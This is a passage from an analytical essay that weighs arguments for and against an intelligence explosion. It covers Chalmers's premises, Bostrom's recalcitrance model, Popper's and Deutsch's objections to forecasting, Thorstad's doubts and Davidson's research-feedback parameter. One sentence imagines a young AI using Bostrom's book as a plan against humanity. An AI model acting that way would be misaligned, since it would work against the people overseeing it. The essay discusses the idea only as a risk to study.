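Carrico and most of the technology scholars ask why people expect superintelligence and how that expectation affects budgets and politics. Advocates would rather hear which step of their argument is wrong. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, rewrote Good's argument for an intelligence explosion as a list of premises in *The Singularity* (2010), so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would also have to reject a specific premise.

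### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. People will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
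3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, but put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat more than one half. The argument doesn't depend on those figures or on Kurzweil's graphs. Chalmers agrees with Scaruffi that software is the harder problem and that hardware trends are a poor guide.

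A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war, a worldwide ban or a general loss of interest. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and attacked it on the IEET website. He complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, and he took "absent defeaters" to mean "unless anything gets in the way". On that reading, the argument would be almost empty. The published paper answers both complaints. Under its definition of a defeater, if intelligent machines turned out to be bad at designing better ones, that would show that a premise was false rather than count as a defeater.

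Chalmers is less clear about shortages, saying that a lack of resources could count as either a defeater or a missing ability and that the choice will not matter much. The choice does matter a good deal if progress stops because nobody can make enough chips or electricity. If that shortage counts as a defeater, his conclusion remains true even if no superintelligence ever arrives.

Chalmers has two main arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, in that its parts obey physical laws. Engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely, and a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The philosopher John Searle objects that such a simulation might not understand anything. Chalmers replies that, for this purpose, he can measure intelligence by behavior alone, because a machine that produced superintelligent work would transform the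 world whether or not it understood that work. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on processes that no ordinary computer can imitate. Chalmers says that, in that case, engineers could build a different kind of machine that uses the same processes.

The other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. Bostrom, himself an advocate, and his colleague Carl Shulman found a weakness in this argument. Anyone who can ask how easily intelligent life evolves must live on a planet where it did, so they would find that evolution had succeeded even if it does so on only one planet in a trillion. In a later reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers accepted that this raised enough doubt to make the evolutionary argument secondary. He also explained that he had arrived at "centuries"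 by allowing one century to simulate the brain's cells and their connections, another for whatever remains of its structure, and a third for its body and surroundings. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science".

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since doing it better does not produce cleverer babies. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain. Machine learning probably is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. This premise looks stronger now than in 2010, because AI companies went on to use machine learning and have kept producing more capable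 systems with it.

For the third premise, Chalmers starts with the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its designer. If each machine can design another that exceeds it by at least that much, a long enough series will reach superintelligence. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the gains might shrink at every step, so that the series levels off. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because a machine counts as the next in the series only if it exceeds its designer by the full amount. That is correct, but somebody still has to show that machines will make gains that large. This claim is the growth premise. Chalmers considers it the most promising place to attack the argument, and the philosopher David Thorstad has since attacked it in detail.

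Scaruffi's doubts about the word "intelligence" weaken the argument less, because Chalmers shows that it can be restated without the word, using two more specific abilities. The first must be able to increase itself, as programming ability might if better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still. The second must be something people care about, such as the ability to do science, and must improve along with the first. If both conditions hold, scientific ability will explode even if general intelligence does not exist. The conditions may not hold for every ability, and Chalmers thinks the case is more plausible for science than for happiness.

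Seven of the 26 commentaries were wholeheartedly skeptical, and by Chalmers's count four of those did not really engage with his premises. The economist Robin Hanson objected instead that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because human intelligence and culture would grow enormously anyway.

Hanson is partly right. A forecast that allows several centuries and makes an exception for catastrophes is easy to accept and very hard to test. Chalmers gives a reason to take superintelligence seriously, but hardly any help in deciding what to do about it this decade.

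### Bostrom without the curves

Bostrom also tries to do without a timetable, writing in the preface to *Superintelligence* that his argument does not assume that a big breakthrough is close or that anyone can predict its date with any precision. He thinks superintelligence is "somewhat likely" to arrive this century, but most of the book is about what would happen afterwards. He argues that people control the fate of gorillas because people have slightly better brains, and that a machine with a much better brain than ours could control our fate in the same way.

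Bostrom's *Superintelligence* opens with growth curves. It reports Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years when people were hunter-gatherers, every 909 years when they farmed, and every 6.3 years under industry. Each change made growth roughly 150 to 250 times faster, and another of that size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom says that he does not place much weight on these numbers, and that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously need not rely on fitting curves to the past. Unlike Vinge, he does not commit to a narrow range of years. His main criticism of surveys of AI experts is that the answers gave too little probability to very late dates.

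Bostrom is equally cautious about the failures that Carrico likes to mention. The pioneers of AI were wrong about how hard the problem was, but Bostrom says their mistake leaves open how great the difficulties are. It does not follow that nobody will ever solve the problem, or that a solution is near.

Bostrom writes that many points in the book are "probably wrong", and that he may have missed something that invalidates all his conclusions. He adds that the alternative views are substantially worse, including the view that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now. The admission is honest and unusual in a best-seller about the future, but it doesn't help readers much because it doesn't identify which points are weak.

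### What a 5 percent chance is worth

Advocates usually argue that superintelligence is worth studying now, even if nobody knows when or whether it will come, because the stakes are very high. Chalmers writes that if there is even a 1 percent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that badly controlled machines will cause a loss worth 100 trillion dollars, roughly a year of world economic output. The expected loss is 5 trillion dollars. Now suppose that a hundred researchers study the problem for twenty years at 300,000 dollars each a year, for a total of 600 million dollars. That is six millionths of the possible loss, so the research pays for itself if it lowers the chance of disaster from 5 percent to 4.9994 percent. This calculation leaves out any deaths, which would make the case for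 research stronger.

Some of Chalmers's commentators thought other subjects mattered more. McDermott named environmental catastrophe and nuclear war, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett named people's dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that one subject's importance does not make another unimportant, and that a hundred people can study superintelligence while thousands study the internet and millions worry about the environment. This is a good answer to Nordmann's complaint about scarce attention as long as the number stays near a hundred, but it gets weaker as the field grows and begins to compete for money and talent.

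The calculation also assumes that research lowers the risk. Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All* raises the possibility that research increases it. For every scenario in which Bostrom's advice saves people, a reader can imagine another in which it kills them. A young AI might, for example, use his book as a plan. But these scenarios cancel out only if they are about equally likely. Seat belts can trap drivers in burning cars, but drivers wear them because crashes without fire are much more common. Safety engineers know this from crash records, though, and nobody has such records for superintelligence. Chalmers concedes that research might not help, and says people cannot judge whether it will without doing some first.

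### Can made-up probabilities justify anything?

Many critics are suspicious of numbers like the 5 percent in the example because it was not derived from anything. The physicist David Deutsch and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker discussed such numbers with the podcaster Joseph Walker in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch said that anyone who offers a probability of AI doom has already lost the argument. If she says zero, she is claiming that no evidence could ever change her mind. If she says one in a million, her opponent replies that this is far too high for the end of civilization, so she must do whatever he recommends, whatever the sacrifice. Deutsch thinks they have then argued about what she believes and learned nothing about the world.

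Bostrom himself has described the problem with letting large stakes make up for any lack of evidence. In a short dialogue he published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal does not believe him, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a minuscule chance that he is honest seems to make handing over the wallet a good bet. By the same reasoning, Pascal should give all his money to anyone who promises a large enough reward.

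The calculation about the hundred researchers avoids this problem because its loss is finite and its cost is modest. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, removing it completely would save an expected 100 million dollars, and the research would cost six times that. So the argument fails when the probability is low enough, as it should. It also supports only a limited amount of research. The opponent in Deutsch's story wants obedience whatever the sacrifice, which even a 5 percent risk would not justify.

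An official who refuses to name a probability still has to approve or reject the budget. With the figures above, rejecting it on grounds of cost makes sense only if she thinks the research would lower the chance of disaster by less than six in a million. She can decide whether she thinks that by examining the arguments, as Deutsch recommends, without knowing whether the true risk is 2 percent or 20 percent.

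Pinker defended numerical forecasts in general. He said that people who bet on their beliefs have a reason to be careful, and that forecasters who attach probabilities to political events tend to outperform pundits who tell stories. But he thought that with "spectacular ignorance" people may in effect be choosing numbers at random. He was right to distinguish the two cases. A forecaster who gives thousands of probabilities about elections and wars soon learns whether the things she calls 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. Nobody has been able to check superintelligence forecasts this way, so a figure of 5 percent gives readers no reason to believe it, though it does show what the forecaster believes and what would follow if he were right.

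### Popper's proof about the growth of knowledge

A more radical objection is that nobody could ever have good reasons for such a forecast. The philosopher Karl Popper developed it against Marxists and others who claimed to have discovered the laws of history, an approach he called historicism. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the short version from the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which has five steps:

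1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on human history.
2. Nobody can predict scientifically how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of history can support such predictions.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

Almost everyone accepts the first step, and the last three follow fairly easily from the first two, so the argument depends mainly on the second. Popper defended it by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If an engineer in 1957 had understood exactly how the internet would work, that understanding would have been knowledge in 1957 rather than a future discovery. Popper granted that this was not a strict proof. He later published a longer argument that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own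 future results by scientific methods.

The technology blogger Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, compares Kurzweil's exponential laws with the laws of history that Popper attacked. He objects to people presenting predictions like Kurzweil's as science, though not to their imagining the future, and he thinks some of Kurzweil's predictions were close. Popper had noticed that prophets enjoy belonging to a small group with special knowledge, and that they run little risk of exposure because they can always retreat to a vaguer prediction.

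Deutsch goes further than Perone. As the blogger Zender explains, Deutsch separates prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He holds that when new knowledge will significantly affect an outcome, no good explanation can give even its probability. People in 1900, for example, had no idea of nuclear power, so they did not consider it unlikely. Deutsch once made this case to the Oxford Transhumanists, whose previous speaker had been Yudkowsky. According to *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, he told them that they could not apply expected-utility calculations to the future, because they did not know the possible outcomes or the choices they would have.

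In *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a reader of Bostrom describes how Deutsch's philosophy led them to give up a belief they had held for about a decade, that AI was humanity's greatest threat.

### Predicting a solution without knowing it

Popper shows that nobody can describe a discovery in full before making it. But a forecaster can predict that people will solve a problem without knowing how they will do it. President Kennedy proposed in May 1961 to land a man on the Moon within the decade. NASA chose its method, in which a small landing craft separates from a ship in lunar orbit, more than a year later. An adviser could have correctly predicted success in 1961 without knowing about the landing craft.

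Bostrom made a prediction of this type in 2014, when he wrote that programs for the board game Go were improving by about one rank a year and at that rate might beat the human world champion in about a decade. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the strongest players in the world in 2016 and the top-ranked player in 2017. Bostrom was right that machines would win but much too cautious about the date, because researchers found a much stronger method, combining neural networks with search, that the trend did not include. Popper's argument is a good reason to distrust dates, but a weaker reason to distrust the claim that somebody will eventually succeed.

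A forecast that a problem will be solved needs a reason to think a solution exists, because some problems have none. For more than two thousand years, mathematicians tried to draw a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this was impossible. A forecaster in 1800 who expected success within a century would have had no good reason to think that a solution existed. Forecasters of human-level machine intelligence do have such a reason, because human brains already have that level of intelligence. No known object is far more intelligent than a human, so forecasting superintelligence requires a further argument that humans are far below the limit of possible intelligence.

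Deutsch himself told Pinker that he saw no sign yet of machines with general intelligence but was sure that someone would eventually build one. His reason is that a universal computer can perform any computation that a physical object can, including those in a brain, so a suitable program must exist. This is quite a reasonable prediction about the growth of knowledge. He also guessed that it would not happen for a very long time, which is harder to defend on his own principles, since the missing idea could presumably turn up at any moment.

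Deutsch's claim about probabilities also seems too strong. Each drug trial produces new knowledge, and nobody knows the result in advance. But roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials eventually wins approval, so a company that expected nine in ten of its drugs to succeed would be making a mistake. Forecasters can estimate that rate from thousands of earlier drugs. Superintelligence has no such record, so his warning applies much better to it than to new knowledge in general.

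Popper said his argument did not rule out predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, as economists do. Chalmers's argument is partly of this kind, since it describes what will follow if human-level AI arrives and nothing interferes. But his first premise is that human-level AI will arrive, and Popper would probably object to that. Some of Marx's defenders similarly say that Marx described tendencies rather than inevitable events, as Mises Wire notes in a discussion of Popper's argument. A tendency is a more modest claim, but it is only useful if its supporters can say what might stop it.

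### Jet packs and domed cities

Pinker's best-known objection is simpler than Popper's. In 2008 he wrote that being able to imagine a future is "not evidence that it is likely or even possible". As a child he had heard about domed cities, underwater cities, jet-pack commuting, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars, and none of them had arrived.

Pinker is right that being able to imagine a future doesn't make it likely, and his point is a useful caution against trusting vivid scenarios. It doesn't refute Chalmers or Good, who offer reasons rather than scenarios. Pinker's comparison is also weakened because most of the inventions he cites failed because they were impractical or too few people wanted to pay for them. Engineers flew a working jet pack in 1961, for example, but its fuel lasted about twenty seconds and hardly anyone needed one. Companies badly want machines that can do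 intellectual work, so lack of demand is unlikely to be the reason if superintelligence fails to arrive.

Pinker later applied the same suspicion to disasters in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he remarks that frightening scenarios are easy to invent and always find an audience. The examples in his introduction include Frankenstein, the population bomb and the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail when the year 2000 began. Y2K is an awkward example for him because it may look like a false alarm only because people prevented the disaster. Computers mostly kept working, but programmers had spent years repairing them at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

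Some of the essay is now out of date. Pinker wrote that AI systems worked only where no step-by-step or abstract reasoning was necessary, and that each was an "idiot savant" with little ability outside its own task. People now use a single system to write software, prove theorems and draft contracts. His more lasting point is that a machine has to learn about the world by testing its ideas, and that a faster chip does not make a field of wheat grow sooner. Deutsch agreed that this makes a sudden explosion implausible. The need for testing is a real obstacle in medicine and farming, but a much smaller one in mathematics or programming, where a machine can check many of its results within seconds.

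### Ridicule and better critics

Advocates often complain that critics mock people instead of addressing their arguments. In *The singularity overview and framework* (2012), a philosophy blogger asked why anyone should deride the subject, since the arguments are interesting in themselves and, if correct, would have serious consequences.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, was much angrier. His *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017) responded to *Know Thy Futurist*, a *Boston Review* essay by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. She had sorted futurists into four groups by whether they were optimists and whether they believed in a singularity. By Alexander's account, she described each group's wealth, race, sex and supposed insecurities in detail, but never argued about whether a singularity would happen. He compared her with Samuel Madden, an Irish clergyman whose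 1733 novel was about letters sent back from the twentieth century. Madden imagined a 1990s with no new technology, and his main message was that Catholics would still be bad.

The comparison is funny and partly fair. If O'Neil meant to show that the singularity would not come, the wealth of its believers was the wrong evidence. But she could reasonably have been asking whose problems the forecasters notice, and their wealth is relevant to that question. Someone who has never had trouble getting a loan may worry less about software that rejects loan applications. Alexander answers that the same people often work on both kinds of problem. His example is a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, whose organizers cared mainly about superintelligence but gave a good deal of time to biased algorithms.

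Alexander's own view is not much better supported than the one he attacks. He feels "pretty sure" that the future will be grander than the past, whether it turns out well or badly. He gives examples but no real argument.

Aaron Saenz, a writer for the technology site Singularity Hub, had made a calmer complaint in 2010, that the singularity needed better critics. His complaint seems to apply even to academics, since the four skeptics passed over Chalmers's premises. But there were better critics, such as Scott Aaronson, who granted in *The Singularity Is Far* that people might have superintelligent AI in a hundred years but argued that this was less likely than his fellow nerds supposed. Evidence could narrow that disagreement about probability, and it doesn't require either side to be foolish or cultish.

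### Who owes the evidence?

"There will be no superintelligence" is also a forecast. It makes a claim about every discovery in the period it covers, so Popper's argument counts against it at least as much as against Kurzweil's forecasts. When Scaruffi suggests the year 3450 for a robot that plays decent football, he makes a claim about fourteen centuries of research. Bostrom therefore thinks that people who want to ignore superintelligence also have a view to defend.

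Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that a long period of accelerating growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim, by which he means one that is improbable before anyone has looked at the particular evidence for it. He argues that such claims need especially strong evidence. For example, if a claim starts with a one in a thousand chance of being true, evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false raises that chance only to about one in a hundred. Thorstad does not say that such growth is impossible, but he thinks people should give it a low probability until advocates produce many excellent reasons for it.

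Thorstad's rule is sound, but how much evidence a forecast needs depends on what it claims. An advocate who says that machines will go from human level to vastly superhuman in a few days is making an extraordinary claim and needs a great deal of evidence. Chalmers allows decades for the same change, so he needs less. Someone who says only that machines will probably surpass people at most intellectual work eventually, by whatever route, needs less still. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, so he and the more cautious advocates disagree mainly about how fast and how far machines would improve after that.

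A critic who withholds judgment, and says only that the advocates have not proved their case, needs no evidence about the future. She has to find a real fault in their argument, but she doesn't have to show that the conclusion is false, just as a jury can acquit a man without deciding that he is innocent.

Her position is respectable, but she cannot consistently call research on superintelligence a waste of money. To say that, she would have to believe either that the danger is very unlikely or that the research would do no good, and she would need to give reasons. Many critics, including Bareis and colleagues, first withhold judgment and then recommend that people worry about something else.

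## Is runaway growth in machine intelligence well supported?

Critics can state their complaint about thin evidence most precisely against the growth premise, because it is a claim about the shape of a curve. Growth in machine intelligence may keep accelerating, or it may level off long before superintelligence.

### The growth equation

Let I stand for a machine's intelligence, and suppose that it grows at the rate

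dI/dt = c × I^p

Here c sets the pace at the start, and p measures how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own growth. If p is 1, a machine that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If p is below 1, doubling the intelligence less than doubles the speed of improvement, so the percentage growth rate falls over time. If p is above 1, doubling the intelligence more than doubles the speed, and I reaches infinity in a finite time, which is 1/(c × (p − 1)) years when I starts at 1.

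If I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year, growth begins at 10 percent a year whatever the value of p.

| p | Formula for I after t years | Year 2 | Year 10 | Years until I reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 1.25 | Diverges | 9.9 |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 1.22 | 2.72 | 46 |
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 1.21 | 2.25 | 180 |

After two years the highest and lowest curves differ by only about 3 percent. A forecaster with two years of slightly noisy data could not tell them apart, just as nobody can tell from the early part of Scaruffi's S-curves how high they will level off.

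How fast intelligence grows depends on c as well as p. With p at 1.1 and the same c, the curve takes a century to diverge. With p at exactly 1 but c at 0.7, intelligence doubles every year and grows a thousandfold in ten years. No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent, so the equation must stop applying before the curve diverges. Advocates and critics disagree about what p is, what determines it, and how long it would stay high.

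### Bostrom's ratio and Chalmers's proportion

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the rate of change in a machine's intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort going into the machine, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence.

Suppose the machine does most of its own design work, so that optimization power rises in proportion to I. Then p is 1 if recalcitrance stays constant, and 0.5 if recalcitrance rises as the square root of I because improvements get harder to find. Bostrom's example of an explosion assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that improvements get easier as the machine gets better. Dividing I by 1/I gives I², so p is 2.

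His model also includes outside designers, who on their own would double the machine's ability every 18 months. According to Thorstad, the machine's help means that its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in about 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. These figures follow if time is measured from the point when the machine contributes as much design effort as everyone else combined.

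Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that any gain in intelligence brings an equally large percentage gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, it can design a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After 48 such generations, the latest machine is about a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If each generation takes a year, growth is exponential and the 48 generations take about half a century, which fits the decades that Chalmers allows.

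Chalmers also considers machines that get faster as well as more intelligent. Suppose the first one takes two years to design a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent and works twice as fast. The next design takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., never exceeds four years, however many generations there are. In the growth equation, this corresponds to a p of a little over 8. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would stop the series, but his example shows how much an explosion depends on the assumption that each design takes half as long as the last.

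### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad, who teaches philosophy at Vanderbilt University, disputes these growth assumptions. He gives five reasons to doubt the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving machines will go through a long period of accelerating growth and become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

One of Thorstad's arguments is the burden of proof described earlier, and he uses arithmetic to show how extraordinary the claim is. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. Thorstad considers exponential growth often too slow for an explosion, and most models of one therefore use hyperbolic growth, in which p is above 1. This fairly describes Bostrom's model. However, a thousandfold increase in twenty years would be enough for Chalmers, and it would still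 worry people who fear losing control of machines.

Another reason to doubt runaway growth is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish near the surface are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Engineers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only with much more research effort, because the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves rather than from the researchers.

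The drug figures are the least convincing of these, because regulators also began to demand much more testing. But the general pattern is well established, and even people who expect an intelligence explosion usually include it in their models.

Bottlenecks are a third reason for doubt. If a job takes ten hours and one of them is spent waiting for a machine, speeding up the other nine can make the whole job at most ten times faster. AI research has several such bottlenecks. Thorstad suggests that researchers may already be close to the best possible versions of some algorithms. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can quickly make thousands of times more efficient.

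Luuk (2026) models the bottleneck mathematically in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. In the model, intelligence is the probability that a researcher picks the best available hypothesis to test rather than a random one. Greater intelligence means fewer wasted tests, but it does not make any test quicker. A perfect researcher, who always picks correctly, can therefore be at most ten times as fast as one who does so a tenth of the time. If one hypothesis in ten is productive anyway, the advantage is only about fivefold, because the weaker researcher often succeeds by luck. In the simulations, a perfect researcher needed about 9 units of time to finish when tests were quick and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long.

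The model limits the advantage partly by definition, because a researcher in it cannot be better than perfect or invent a quicker test. Luuk also accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work. Much AI research is digital, but the largest training runs still take months.

Thorstad's fourth reason is that growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, more power makes them overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Many forecasters expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s, and most of the others thought it had already ended. Chips therefore cannot go on improving in the same way forever, but this does not show that the limit on machine intelligence lies below superintelligence, and human brains run on about 20 watts.

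Thorstad's last reason, which may be the most important, is that computers' performance at difficult tasks has improved much more slowly than their computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modeling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but he thinks few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence rises this slowly with computing power, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

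### His case against Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with an example. Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that the example covers only one moment in the history of computing, when progress was unusually easy because the easy discoveries were still available. It is not evidence about the fortieth round of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability are different things. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

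These objections succeed. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only until machines reach superintelligence, but one example from the beginning of computing cannot support even that limited claim.

Bostrom suggests that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might stay low because engineers could quickly simplify the first simulated brain, feed a machine the entire Library of Congress, or buy more hardware. Thorstad accepts that all three could bring improvements but sees no reason why the improvements would continue as far as superintelligence. People already have the Library of Congress, and it has not made them superintelligent. Bostrom also suggests that a single insight about software might be enough to reach superintelligence, or that a machine might cross a threshold in general reasoning and then start improving itself. Thorstad replies that these suggestions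 mostly restate the hypothesis without giving evidence for it.

Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, falls as 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence. He bases this on past growth in computing. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while people put in roughly the same effort, each unit of improvement must be getting easier in inverse proportion to its capacity. Thorstad objects that effort did not stay the same, since doubling chip capacity took eighteen times as much research by the end of the period as at the start. He also objects that the doubling was in hardware capacity, which is different from intelligence.

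The objection about effort is weaker than he thinks. The eighteenfold rise is in the effort needed to double chip capacity, whereas recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of it. At one doubling every two years, capacity grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. The last doubling therefore added about 1.5 million times as much capacity as the first, for eighteen times the effort, so the effort per unit fell by a factor of about 80,000. Using this figure in Bostrom's ratio lowers p from 2 to about 1.8, which is still well above 1.

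The objection about intelligence is much stronger. If each doubling of chip capacity adds the same amount of intelligence, each such gain needed eighteen times as much research by 2014 as in 1971. On that assumption, recalcitrance rose, and Thorstad is right that Bostrom's model would not give even exponential growth. The same history of chips can support either side, depending on how much intelligence a better chip adds.

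In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues against being confident that rapid growth in machine intelligence will continue through many orders of magnitude, a narrower position than the title may suggest. He allows that machines may approach the human level, and he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea. He also says that harder research may not much hinder a "hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. At one point he says that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", but his arguments support only doubt about it.

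He also accepts that AI might be dangerous without an explosion, though he thinks that case is harder to make. If machines improve slowly, rival projects have time to catch up, so one machine is less likely to dominate the world. People also have time to react, and today's safety work may be irrelevant to future machines.

### What quantity is growing?

Whether a machine's gains look linear or exponential depends on the scale. In chess's Elo system, a player with a 400-point lead has expected odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against an opponent who never improves grow exponentially, multiplying by ten every four years. Thorstad's survey therefore cannot establish by itself that intelligence grows slowly, because its ratings could be converted to a scale on which the same programs improve exponentially.

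The growth equation has the same difficulty. If a forecaster plots the logarithm of I instead of I, the exponential curve becomes a straight line. The curve with p at 2 still diverges in year 10, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit. But nobody will ever observe an infinite intelligence, so forecasters have only the earlier part of the curve, where its shape depends on the units they choose.

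Thorstad invites advocates to supply a measure that shows consistent exponential growth. One candidate is now the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which has grown exponentially for several years. This measure does not settle the matter, because a system that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as intelligent, or twice as good at AI research.

A 2023 paper in *Philosophy & Technology* argues that the confusion goes deeper. It calls the technological singularity one of the most obscure concepts in AI, perhaps comparable to mind or soul in philosophy, and presents a trilemma:

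- If "singularity" has its literal, mathematical sense, it describes a point at which an equation breaks down, and such points probably never occur in nature.
- If the word is a metaphor for rapid and radical change, the data do not establish that one is coming, because the same curves fit growth that later levels off.
- If it has neither sense, claims about the singularity are meaningless.

The paper concludes that people should stop using the concept. Its point about data is good, and the two-year column in the table above shows why. But the same uncertainty counts against the paper's own preference for S-curves, which it defends with a "natural law" taken from the growth of animal populations. That law implies that growth has a ceiling but does not give its level.

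The argument about the literal sense is weaker. Physicists know that their equations break down at the center of a black hole, yet black holes exist and can swallow stars. If p is 2, the machine in the example becomes a hundred times as intelligent by year 9.9, and people could be in serious trouble even if the equation failed soon afterward. The paper accepts that machines might exceed human intelligence without a singularity. An advocate could drop the word "singularity" and still claim that p is above 1.

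### Can more researchers offset harder research?

Advocates have a good reply to the fishing comparison. Even if the fish become fewer and warier, the catch still grows if the number of anglers rises quickly enough. A company cannot double its human staff every few months, but once AI does the research, the company can run more AI researchers on the same chips by making its software more efficient.

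Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, uses a number called r to weigh the effect of more researchers against that of harder problems. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) writes that r is commonly estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of the inputs to AI research. Algorithmic efficiency means how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing.

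If r is 2, doubling the inputs doubles efficiency twice. The company can then run four times as much automated research on its existing chips, more than the initial doubling, so the next round goes faster. If r is one half, doubling the inputs raises efficiency by only about 41 percent, and the process slows down. In the simplest model, p equals 2 − 1/r. An r of 2 gives a p of 1.5, an r of 1 gives a p of 1, which is exponential growth, and an r of two-thirds gives a p of 0.5.

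By this measure, Thorstad's figures for Moore's law support the advocates surprisingly well. Chip capacity grew by about 35 percent a year and research effort by about 7 percent, so r was about 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but each one increased capacity so much that an automated chip industry could have had runaway growth, if better chips did proportionally more research and factories kept up. Both are large assumptions. Davidson avoids the one about factories by considering only software, with the amount of hardware fixed.

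Nobody knows the value of r for AI software. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. It warns that some estimates could change by nearly a factor of ten under different assumptions. If research inputs grow fourfold a year and efficiency triples, r is about 0.8 and growth slows down. If efficiency instead improves tenfold, r is about 1.7 and growth explodes.

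Davidson examines one reason estimates of r may be too high. Some new algorithms help only a little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones, and companies have been making their runs larger every year. Growth in computing therefore makes the algorithms look better than they would if hardware were fixed. In his hypothetical example, a company finds that its 2026 algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient as its 2025 algorithms, but only 2.5 times as efficient when it tests both on the smaller computing budget of 2025.

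He thinks the effect is probably small, because companies likely compare algorithms every few months. But in his example it would lower r by about a quarter, which is enough to reduce an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9 and change the forecast from accelerating growth to slowing growth. Davidson asks companies to publish the data needed to estimate the correction.

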